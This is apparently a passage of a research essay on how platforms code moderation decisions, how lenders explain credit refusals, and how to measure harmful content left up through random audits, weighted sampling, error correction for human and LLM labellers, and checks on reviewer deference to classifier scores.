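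The model faces no legal risk or compliance costs, so Ranucci and colleagues argue that catch-all reporting may come partly from the form itself. Their validation gives this result little support. One author, who has no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The annotator agreed with about 30% of the model's individual assignments (precision 0.298), and with only 12% of its catch-all assignments. If that rate held throughout, only about 160 of the 1,330 catch-all assignments would stand. With only one annotator, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the model, the annotator or the categories.

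The experiment also differs from platform practice because the model could assign several categories to a passage, while a platform has to choose a single main one. The model often added the catch-all to a specific category, for example 352 times alongside scams. These cases show that both categories applied, but not which one the model would have assigned if it were limited to one.

The form itself is better evidence, and anyone can check it without a classifier. The catch-all's sub-types include adult sexual material, nudity, age-specific restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't permit. Other categories, such as those for protecting minors and for unsafe or prohibited products, already cover much of this. The categories also mostly describe harms, while many platform rules don't concern harm. For example, a marketplace that suspends a seller for failing an identity check has no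 specific category to choose. Wikipedia is an extreme case, because its terms appear to match only two of the 14 specific categories.

Bad design explains why the catch-all category is always available, but not why platforms using the same form behave so differently. YouTube and Snapchat cut their use of the catch-all without waiting for a new form, and LinkedIn used the election category when it wanted to. Facebook described the facts of millions of cases in two stock sentences, which the form did not require. Some variation is legitimate because services differ in what they moderate. On balance, the form makes it easy for platforms to avoid being specific, and several have done so more than they needed to.

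Ranucci and colleagues propose a new mandatory field for the kind of rule enforced, such as harm-based, commercial or procedural. This would let the marketplace record a failed identity check without reporting it as a harm. Like Trujillo and colleagues, they would also make the specific sub-types mandatory. YouTube's keywords suggest that if "other" stays on the list, a platform can fill in every mandatory field without adding any information.

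### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

The rules for American lenders are worded more strictly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can state them at once or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. In practice, notices list no more than four reasons.

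This duty still applies in 2026. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau clarified in 2022 that the duty applied in full to complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal. A 2026 rule then removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Neither step changed the statute or the official interpretation that require accurate reasons.

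Congress expected the law to reduce discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and wanted it to show applicants where they fell short. The rules don't require detailed advice, even though the second purpose suggests it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short or how much longer would have been enough.

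The rules also let the lender decide how to pick the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or for all applicants. These methods can give different reasons for the same person.

### One applicant, two first reasons

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 200 points. It deducts 1 point for each percent of available credit in use and 30 for each late payment, adds 5 for each year of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 170. An applicant who uses 80% of her credit and has two late payments and three years of history gets 200 − 80 − 60 + 15 = 75 points, so the lender refuses her.

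The lender explains the refusal by comparing her with a reference applicant who would pass. In a simple additive model like this one, each factor's contribution is the difference between the two people on that factor, multiplied by that factor's points. Reference A has 230 points and reference B has 180.

| Factor | Applicant | Reference A | Points lost against A | Reference B | Points lost against B |
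|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 80% | 30% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 30 |
| Years of history | 3 | 12 | 45 | 14 | 55 |
| Total | | | 155 | | 105 |

The first reason is late payments when the applicant is compared with reference A and short history when the applicant is compared with reference B. The applicant, the model and the decision are the same, and the arithmetic is correct both times. With only three factors, a notice could list them all, and only the order would change. With 50 factors, a notice would leave most of them out, so the choice of reference could determine which ones the applicant hears about.

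Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her revolving credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap between her and the sample. They then compared her with people who had narrowly passed and whose delinquency histories were more like hers. This group used 27% of its revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the largest contributor.

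Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a common practice of choosing a reference with very high values on every factor. Comparing an applicant with such a person shows how far she is from ideal, but may not explain much about why she missed the cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. That argument favours B over A here, but many people can have 180 points, and each could produce a different order. Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing what to disclose gives the decision-maker considerable power, which it may use for its own benefit. A lender that wants to avoid disputes about its late-payment records could prefer B for that reason alone.

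### Shapley attribution

The subtraction in the table works because each factor adds or removes points independently. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on another. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo handle this with Shapley attribution, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players.

The method starts from the reference applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. Each switch changes the score, and the change goes to the factor just switched. Because the result can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. With two factors there are two orders, so the contribution of factor 1 is:

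E₁ = ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

Here f is the model's score, D is the declined applicant's values, and A is the accepted reference's values. The factors' contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to score, so six factors require 64 model runs for each reference.

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means a higher predicted risk. A short history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's score, but neither adds anything alone. Whichever of the two is switched second gets the whole 4, so averaging over both orders gives each 2. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore list delinquency and inquiries.

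But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points of risk, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had reported that figure wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much the score improves when each is corrected alone can also miss the cause of a penalty. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither problem any weight. Shapley attribution would assign half the penalty to each.

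### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved on a particular case. Shanklin and colleagues show that different tests can rank different explanation methods as more faithful, so measuring faithfulness may not settle which method a lender or auditor should use.

Researchers have compared three tests for explanations of a classifier's score. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in score when someone alters the input, and it should be low. Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the score drops, which should be little. Comprehensiveness removes those features and measures the drop, which should be large.

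Shanklin and colleagues then build a model with four features and a score of 20 and compare three explanations that each pick out two features.

| Top features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only these are kept (lower is better) | Score lost when these are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

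Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of changing any one feature but comes last on the other two tests. This is because features 3 and 4 can stand in for each other, which a test that changes one feature at a time can't detect. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

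The researchers built the model to prove that such reversals can happen, so it doesn't show how often they do. They do cite earlier studies that found tests disagreeing in practice. They conclude that no test is best for every purpose, and that anyone choosing one should justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation. For example, a notice meant to help people find errors in their records should perhaps favour factors whose correction would matter most. A bank that instead chooses a test because its own notices do well on it is gaming the measure.

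Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a factor's share of the score gap from what it adds to a lender's knowledge of default risk. Once the lender knows an applicant's payment history and recent inquiries, high credit use may add little information, even if it accounts for a large share of the gap. "High credit use" would then be the true reason for the refusal but a poor indicator of default, the harm the lender fears.

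### How to check a code

The simplest check is to calculate the share of each platform's decisions that carry a catch-all code. A single figure for the whole database would mostly describe whichever company files the most records. A high share shows that the codes are uninformative, but a falling share doesn't show that they have become accurate. If a regulator set a limit of 10%, a platform could meet it by relabelling thousands of vague cases as "scams".

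Blind recoding can catch posts wrongly coded as "scams". Two people who can't see the recorded code read the post and the list of codes, and each picks the most specific code that fits. They must pick the most specific one because the catch-all code fits every removal, so a coder asked only whether it was true would always have to agree. Suppose the coders review 200 removals and agree on 150, and the recorded code matches their choice in 90 of those. The other 60 codes are probably wrong or too vague. The 50 disagreements suggest that the categories overlap or the instructions are unclear. A single coder, as in the study of the 31 services, can't separate these problems. The check covers only the code, so the coders may agree on "violence" for a post that should have stayed up.

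Outsiders can't do this with the European database because it leaves out the posts. The nearest substitute is to match statements with clauses in the platform's written rules. According to Ranucci and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis tried this with 100 TikTok statements and found that both the statements and the clauses were often too broad. An auditor with access to the posts could do much better.

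A third check is to change the factor that the code identifies and run the model again, which requires a stored copy of the input and the model. Suppose an engineer blurs the wounded soldier in the film frame and the score drops from 0.86 to 0.84, but blurring the smoke instead drops it to 0.55. The code "violence" may still identify the right rule, but the classifier wasn't reacting to the violence. This result needs some caution, because a blurred image may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could change the score. In credit records, some figures have to change together. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing it alone would create an impossible record.

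Comparing the stated factors with the unstated ones is a fairer test than requiring that a change in the stated factor reverse the decision. If a factor missing from the notice moves the score more than those on it, the lender should have to explain why it was left out. The test should also change factors in pairs, because two problems sometimes share one penalty. Requiring a reversal would be too strict. The refused applicant with 75 points would have only 135 without her late payments, and only 130 with 14 years of history. Neither change gets her to 170, yet both factors counted against her.

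## Measuring the gap between scores and harm

Reason codes, even correct ones, describe only the posts a platform acted on. To learn how much harm its classifier misses, the platform has to judge posts by a method that doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

### Why the score can't test itself

The platform in the running example removes every post that scores 0.90 or more, so a count of such posts left up would always be zero.

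A more careful method can fail for the same reason. Suppose reviewers once found that, of the 3,000 harmful posts left up each day, 2,700 were among the 50,000 posts scoring between 0.50 and 0.90, and 300 were among the 941,000 or so scoring below 0.50. The platform could then estimate harm daily without new labels by multiplying the number of posts in each band by the share that reviewers had found harmful. If people now reword 3,500 harmful posts that the platform used to catch so that they score below 0.50, the estimate rises from 3,000 to 3,001, while the true number rises to 6,500.

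In *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle*, a 2020 talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference, David Freeman, who worked on fake engagement and scraping at Facebook, argued that blocking bad actors is easier than finding out whether they are there. His principle is that a metric can serve for measurement or detection, "but not both". Once a platform removes whatever a signal finds, the signal no longer indicates how much abuse remains. Freeman concluded that measurement is never finished, because platforms will be tempted to use any good new measure for detection.

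*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that uses score bands to estimate how often people see various kinds of content in about 100 experiments a day. A large language model (LLM) labels a regular sample to keep the bands up to date. In about 300 audits, the system's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct LLM labelling 92% of the time. But in one experiment, Pinterest filtered out posts above a cut-off on the same score. The score-based method showed exposure to one category falling by 27.0%, while direct labelling showed 19.4%. For a second category, the falls were 36.0% and 23.5%. Xu and colleagues describe the results as agreeing in sign and magnitude, and chance could explain either gap. In both cases, though, the score-based method showed the larger fall, as one would expect when the same score is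 used to filter posts and to measure the effect.

### What blocked posts, appeals and reports leave out

The easiest data to collect are the platform's own removals. One of Freeman's slides lists counting them as a method, "Count what you blocked", with the comment "These things have to be bad, right?" Platforms can check whether they were by reviewing a random sample of removals again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a check like this, where two people may label an item and a third settles any disagreement. This estimates precision, the share of removals that were correct, but not recall, the share of harmful items that were removed.

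Appeals also cover only removals, and only those that somebody contests. Suppose again that users appeal 400 wrongful removals and 600 correct ones each day, and that careful reviewers restore the 400. If the platform assumes that every removal without an appeal was right, it will count 400 mistakes in 8,980 removals and estimate its precision at 96%. If it assumes that the appealed removals are typical, its estimate will be 60%. The true figure is 78%. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8%, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026). That percentage is probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate of its error rate. People who earn money from their accounts have more reason to appeal than people who post once a month, so appeals also give a skewed picture of who suffers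 from the mistakes.

User reports can reveal harm that the classifier missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) explains why Pinterest doesn't rely on them. People under-report many harms, and rare violations produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Meta has cited an 80% drop in user reports of high-profile impersonation as a success for its AI systems. The drop may well mean that there were fewer impersonators, but reports would also fall if impersonators disguised themselves better or users gave up reporting.

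A measure of harm that counts only confirmed reports also depends on the platform's judgement and staffing. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), Instagram removed 19 of the 253 and said in 20 cases that it lacked the capacity to review the report. A report that nobody reviews can't be confirmed, however harmful the post is. The group chose the items itself, so these figures don't give a removal rate for reports in general.

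For some harms, a user's report is still better evidence than a reviewer's label. When Meta first published a prevalence figure for bullying, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), it acknowledged that reviewers often can't tell bullying from a joke without knowing the people involved. In some cases, Meta requires a report from the target before it removes content.

### The random audit

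A random audit gives every post left up the same chance of selection, regardless of its score or any complaints. In the running example, 0.30% of the remaining posts are harmful before people adapt and 0.65% afterwards.

A sample of 10,000 posts will contain about 30 harmful ones before and 65 after. Allowing for chance, a count of 30 is compatible with a true rate of 0.20% to 0.43%, and a count of 65 with 0.50% to 0.83%, so the increase is clear. If abuse had halved, the sample would contain only about 15. The audit can therefore distinguish an increase from a decrease, even though the two looked almost identical in the removal figures.

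A sample of 1,000 posts will contain about 3 harmful posts before and 6 or 7 after. That difference is too small to rely on. In about one in six pairs of audits, the later sample would contain no more harmful posts than the earlier one, even though the harm had more than doubled.

To measure exposure, a platform can sample views instead of posts, so that widely seen posts are more likely to be audited. Pinterest does this daily, using an LLM to label the sample. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of violations. Dobi and colleagues warn that more labels don't always help, because day-to-day movements often come from inconsistent labelling or changes in what people post about.

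### Sampling more heavily at high scores

In the first audit, about 9,970 of the 10,000 labels go to harmless posts. The platform can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily from posts that are likely to be harmful, then weighting each result by the number of posts it represents.

Suppose reviewers label 1,100 of the 50,000 posts scoring between 0.50 and 0.90, and 1,600 of the 941,000 below 0.50. Each harmful post they find counts as about 45 posts in the upper band and about 588 in the lower band. On average, they will find about 59 harmful posts in the upper band and half a post in the lower one. The weighted total still averages 3,000. Its margin of error is about 1,100 posts either way, which is the same as the random audit's but takes 2,700 labels instead of 10,000.

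The saving depends on harmful posts having high scores. When 3,500 reworded posts drop below 0.50, reviewers find about six harmful posts in the lower band, each representing about 590. The estimate still averages the correct 6,500, but its margin of error grows to about 3,000, nearly twice that of the random audit. If the platform had used even fewer labels by skipping the lower band, it would have estimated 2,700 harmful posts both before and after the rewording.

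Pinterest's version selects posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score, with a small constant added so that no post has a zero chance. For three policies, this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, making the scores much less accurate left the estimate unbiased but widened its confidence interval by 63%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. Deliberate evasion could do more damage than the simulated loss of accuracy, because it pushes harmful posts towards low scores, which get the fewest labels.

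Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most. This is a reasonable precaution when one post can represent hundreds. But a company that rechecked only rises would correct only the errors that made its figures look bad, which would bias the figures in its favor.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far the reviewers have made no mistakes. Let sensitivity (Se) be the share of harmful posts that reviewers label harmful, and specificity (Sp) the share of harmless posts that they label harmless. If the true prevalence is p, the share they label harmful is:

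q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 for screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

With q = 2%, Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.99, the corrected prevalence is 0.01/0.79, or 1.27%. Of 10,000 posts, then, 127 are harmful, and reviewers recognise 101 of them. They also mislabel 99 of the 9,873 harmless posts, so they call 200 posts harmful in total, which matches q. Almost half of those 200 are harmless, even though reviewers judge harmless posts correctly 99% of the time.

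The same reviewers would make the random audit unreliable. In a sample of 10,000, they would label about 124 posts harmful before people adapted and 151 afterwards. The correction recovers the true rates of 0.30% and 0.65% on average, but counts of that size could differ by 27 by chance. Dobi and colleagues find the same sensitivity to false positives at lower rates. When 0.1% of views are violating, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half the measured violations aren't real. Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and it normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally unless false positives make up a noticeable part of that figure.

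The correction matters even more with weak automatic labellers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Haiku, a small Claude model, to label 1.25 million news-site comments that people had already labelled. Haiku flagged 22.3% as toxic. It caught 65.1% of the comments that people had called toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. Correcting for these errors gives about 7.6%, roughly a third of the uncorrected figure.

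If reviewers label fewer posts harmful than their false-positive rate predicts, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 paper on recommendation errors in which one specificity estimate rested on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero, which readers could mistake for evidence that what was measured never occurs. If a labeller flags nothing, as one did in *Catching One in Five* (2026), no correction can recover the true rate.

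The formula also requires up-to-date error rates. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of ordinary harmful posts but only 40% of reworded ones. A platform that keeps using the old 80% will estimate prevalence at about 0.48% after posters adapt, instead of 0.65%. Pinterest guards against this by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and using current posts to calculate the error rates. This works only if its human reviewers recognise disguised posts that the model misses.

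### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Another way to use cheap model labels is to measure their error and correct for it. In prediction-powered inference, a model labels a large sample, and both the model and people label a separate small one. Suppose the model flags 1.5% of 100,000 posts. On a separate random sample of 2,000, it flags 1.4% and people flag 1.0%. The simplest estimate is 1.0 + (1.5 − 1.4) = 1.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a factor chosen to reduce noise. If the model's labels are useless, the factor should be close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

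*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method for choosing which items people should label. It sends more of the uncertain cases to people and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. Its confidence interval stays valid even if someone checks it repeatedly and stops labeling once it is narrow enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

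A range that wide is useless for a harm that makes up 0.3% of posts, so the saving may not apply to rare violations. The method also shares a weakness with score-based sampling, in that people will seldom review a disguised post if the model gives it a confident harmless rating. Gao and colleagues give every item a minimum chance of human review, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but finding rare disguised posts may still take many labels.

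Freeman's principle also applies to the models that do the labelling. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that LLMs have replaced half of human review requests at Meta, which is also introducing AI tools to measure prevalence. If one model both reviewed posts and measured prevalence with the same instructions, it would find almost nothing wrong with the posts left up, because it had already approved them. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models. Even separate models can make the same mistakes, so people still need to label some posts without seeing either model's decision.

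### Calibration, control sets and drift statistics

When an audit shows that harm has risen, checking calibration by score band helps to find the cause. Reviewers label a random sample from each band and compare the harmful share with the score, or with last month's share. Repeating the check for separate groups can expose errors that cancel out overall. Suppose a quarter of the posts scoring 0.80 to 0.90 are harmful, as in the running example, but the share is 12% for posts in African-American English and 38% for the others. Within that band, the other posts are then about three times as likely to be harmful. The check will miss this difference if reviewers share the classifier's bias and mistake the dialect for abuse, because the two groups will look alike.

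A control set is a fixed collection of posts that the platform rescores whenever it changes the model. Because the posts stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the model, but the set can't be used to detect new slang or evasion. It also stops being a fair test if engineers keep adjusting the model until it does well on those posts.

Labellers need a control set as well. Meta reported that nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, and attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook. If the retrained reviewers relabelled the previous quarter's sample, the results would show how much of each rise came from the labelling. Switching LLMs can also change the measured rate. On one Pinterest policy,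 Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. Dobi and colleagues test each new model against expert labels before using it, and periodically relabel old samples so that the figures stay comparable.

Drift statistics need no labels at all. The population stability index, long used in credit scoring, compares the share of items in each score band now (a) with the share in a reference period (b), and adds up the following over all bands:

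(a − b) × ln(a/b)

By convention, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The table applies the index to three bands (below 0.50, 0.50 to 0.90, and above 0.90) and compares it with the other checks.

| Check | 3,500 posts reworded to score 0.80–0.90 | 3,500 posts reworded to score below 0.50 | New model gives lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 10,000 posts left up | About 30 harmful posts become 65 | About 30 become 65 | More harmful posts, with no sign of the cause |
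| Harmful share within a band | 25% becomes 60% | 0.03% becomes 0.40% | Usually rises in several bands |
| Control set | No change | No change | Scores fall at once |
| Stability index | 0.002 | 0.002 | Large if many posts change band |

The index misses both kinds of rewording because 3,500 posts are only 0.35% of the daily total. It can also raise a false alarm. If a retrained model moved enough harmless posts from the lowest band to the middle one to raise the middle band's share from 5% to 22% of all posts, the index would be 0.29, even though the amount of harm hadn't changed. The index is mainly useful as an easily computed daily warning that somebody should look at the model or the mix of posts.

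### What platforms publish

Meta publishes its view-based prevalence figures as 95% ranges. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, it finds too few examples to give a range, so it gives only an upper limit. The samples come from parts of the services that account for more than 90% of views, and exclude private messages. In the first half of 2026, Meta reported that nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. It attributed the drop to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement.

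YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* defines it as the share of video views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. Reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos. When YouTube introduced the figure in 2021, the NZ Herald published the objection that it depends on YouTube's own rulings, so the rate could fall simply because YouTube decided that fewer videos broke the rules. Google asked an outside expert to examine the sampling, in a review hosted by the consultancy Analysis Group, but even a sound sample can't show whether the reviewers apply the right standard.

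Pinterest measures prevalence more often than Meta reports it, but keeps the actual levels confidential. Dobi and colleagues publish only relative changes and simulations, so outsiders can check the method but not how much harmful content people see.

### Violations are not the same as harm

In all these audits, reviewers judge whether a post breaks a rule. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey by Facebook's AI group, defines the problem as making content and behaviour follow the company's policies. Even a flawless audit will therefore miss any harm that the policy permits and count breaches that are harmless.

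The figures can therefore change when the rules change, even if the content stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Looser rules have the opposite effect. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That could be true even though Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged after it relaxed its rules.

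Facebook (2019) usefully compared prevalence to the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air. But air-quality regulators have health studies that connect concentration to illness, while Meta assumes that the impact of violating content is proportional to its views. Under that assumption, a thousand people who each see one insult count the same as one person who sees a thousand. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of daily users who see at least one violation. That would distinguish the two cases, but the second would score as the smaller problem.

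The most direct alternative is to ask people what happened to them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 about an internal Instagram survey in which roughly one in eight users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's prevalence figures would miss many such approaches because they exclude private messages. But people forget, interpret survey questions differently and may decline to answer, and a survey seldom identifies the posts or messages responsible. Still, the answers don't depend on a classifier's score or a reviewer's reading of the policy, so a large difference between the survey and the prevalence figure is a good reason to investigate.

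Experiments can come closer to establishing cause. A platform can randomly give some users a stricter filter and later compare how many in each group report being threatened or cheated. The field experiment that removed toxic posts from people's feeds used this design, but it measured time spent on social media rather than harm.

Lenders can test their refusals more directly by approving a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse and recording who repays. The lender pays for the extra defaults, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't manage. A platform would find it much harder to justify the equivalent test for threats or child abuse, because the people hurt by the posts it left up would not have agreed to take part.

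## What recorded disagreements between model and reviewer can show

Surveys, experiments and random audits all require new data. A platform that employs reviewers can also use data it already has, from posts on which a reviewer and the classifier reached different decisions. A log of these disagreements can reveal mistakes by the model, mistakes by reviewers and rules that people can't apply consistently, provided that each entry has enough detail to tell these causes apart.

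### What a log entry needs

Suppose the platform removes the still from the war film at a score of 0.86 and a reviewer restores it. If the log says only "removed, then restored", either the model or the reviewer may have been wrong. Or both may have been right, because the platform narrowed its ban to gratuitous violence before the reviewer saw the image. A useful entry has these fields:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
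|---|---|
| The item and its context, as each judge saw them | The author may have edited the post between the two decisions |
| Score and model version | Engineers may chase a mistake that the current model no longer makes |
| Threshold version | A score of 0.86 means removal at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90 |
| Policy version | Two judges who applied different rules correctly look as if they disagree |
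| Both decisions and both reason codes | Judges may agree on a removal for incompatible reasons |
| Whether the reviewer saw the score | Agreement may only be deference |
| How the item reached the reviewer | Appeals get mixed up with random samples |
| Final resolution, and who made it | Nobody can tell a settled case from an abandoned one |

### Disagreements that never reach the log

If the log's entries come only from appeals, every entry starts with a removal, because nobody appeals a post that stays up. In the running example, the log gains 400 wrongful removals a day both before and after people reword their harmful posts, even though the number of harmful posts that stay up rises from 3,000 to 6,500.

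A log of moderators' everyday actions can have the same gap. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million actions by the moderators of 24 Reddit communities over five years. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, where two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. Bots were involved in almost half of the disputed cases. In most of those, a bot acted first and a human reversed its decision, typically by restoring a comment the bot had removed. Some of the bots' filters were crude. One that enforced a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren".

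Bots evidently removed too much, but this log could hardly have shown them removing too little. When a bot misses a comment, it usually takes no action, so if a human later removes the comment, the log contains one undisputed removal. Some reversals also had nothing to do with the comment itself. Moderators sometimes take down a whole thread while they review it and then reinstate it, and almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators reviewed their thread. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the one-in-seven figure may not hold for the rest of Reddit.

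A random audit of posts left up can supply the misses.

### Reviewers who can see the score

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may simply accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where 410 crowdworkers assigned theme labels, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The labels from workers who saw no suggestions overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. For other workers, who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

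The suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the suggestions. People labeling independently applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw the suggestions applied it to 19. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers new to a task may be easier to sway than trained moderators.

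Experts can be swayed too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The page marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the correct grade. When the work deserved 8, their grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the wrong grade supposedly came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an AI system. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% by regression, though the plain averages differ by only 14%. When the work deserved 2, the stated source made no detectable difference. The experiment didn't test moderators, but if they behave the same way, they will be more inclined to let a model's wrongful removals stand than its misses.

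The best evidence against widespread deference comes from a real admissions process at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission on a scale of 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

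That result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The higher score could therefore have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, from 4% to 5%. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score triggered a decision by itself. A moderator judging a short post with a long queue waiting has less other information to weigh against the classifier's score, and less time to weigh it.

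People also differ in how much they defer to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while sceptical annotators changed more labels that were already right. Warning people that the AI can err may help a little. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others.

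When reviewers defer to the classifier's score, the enforcement system looks better than it is. In the running example, precision is 78%, so reviewers who couldn't see the score would reverse 22% of removals. If seeing the score led them to let half of those mistakes stand, they would reverse only 11%, and the platform would report a precision of 89%.

For some items, two reviewers should judge independently, without seeing the score, the model's decision or each other's. If the first reviewer disagrees with the model, the second helps show which of them is the outlier. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that learns from moderation logs which cases moderators are most likely to disagree on and sends those to a panel. This finds unclear rules efficiently, but the chosen cases are unusually hard, so a platform also needs a random sample to estimate how often its reviewers disagree overall.

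### Why 97% agreement can be poor

Suppose a model and a blind reviewer judge 1,000 posts. Both flag 10, both clear 960, and each flags 15 that the other clears. They agree on 97% of the posts, but each confirms only 10 of the other's 25 flags. If the reviewer had marked every post clear, they would have agreed on 97.5%.

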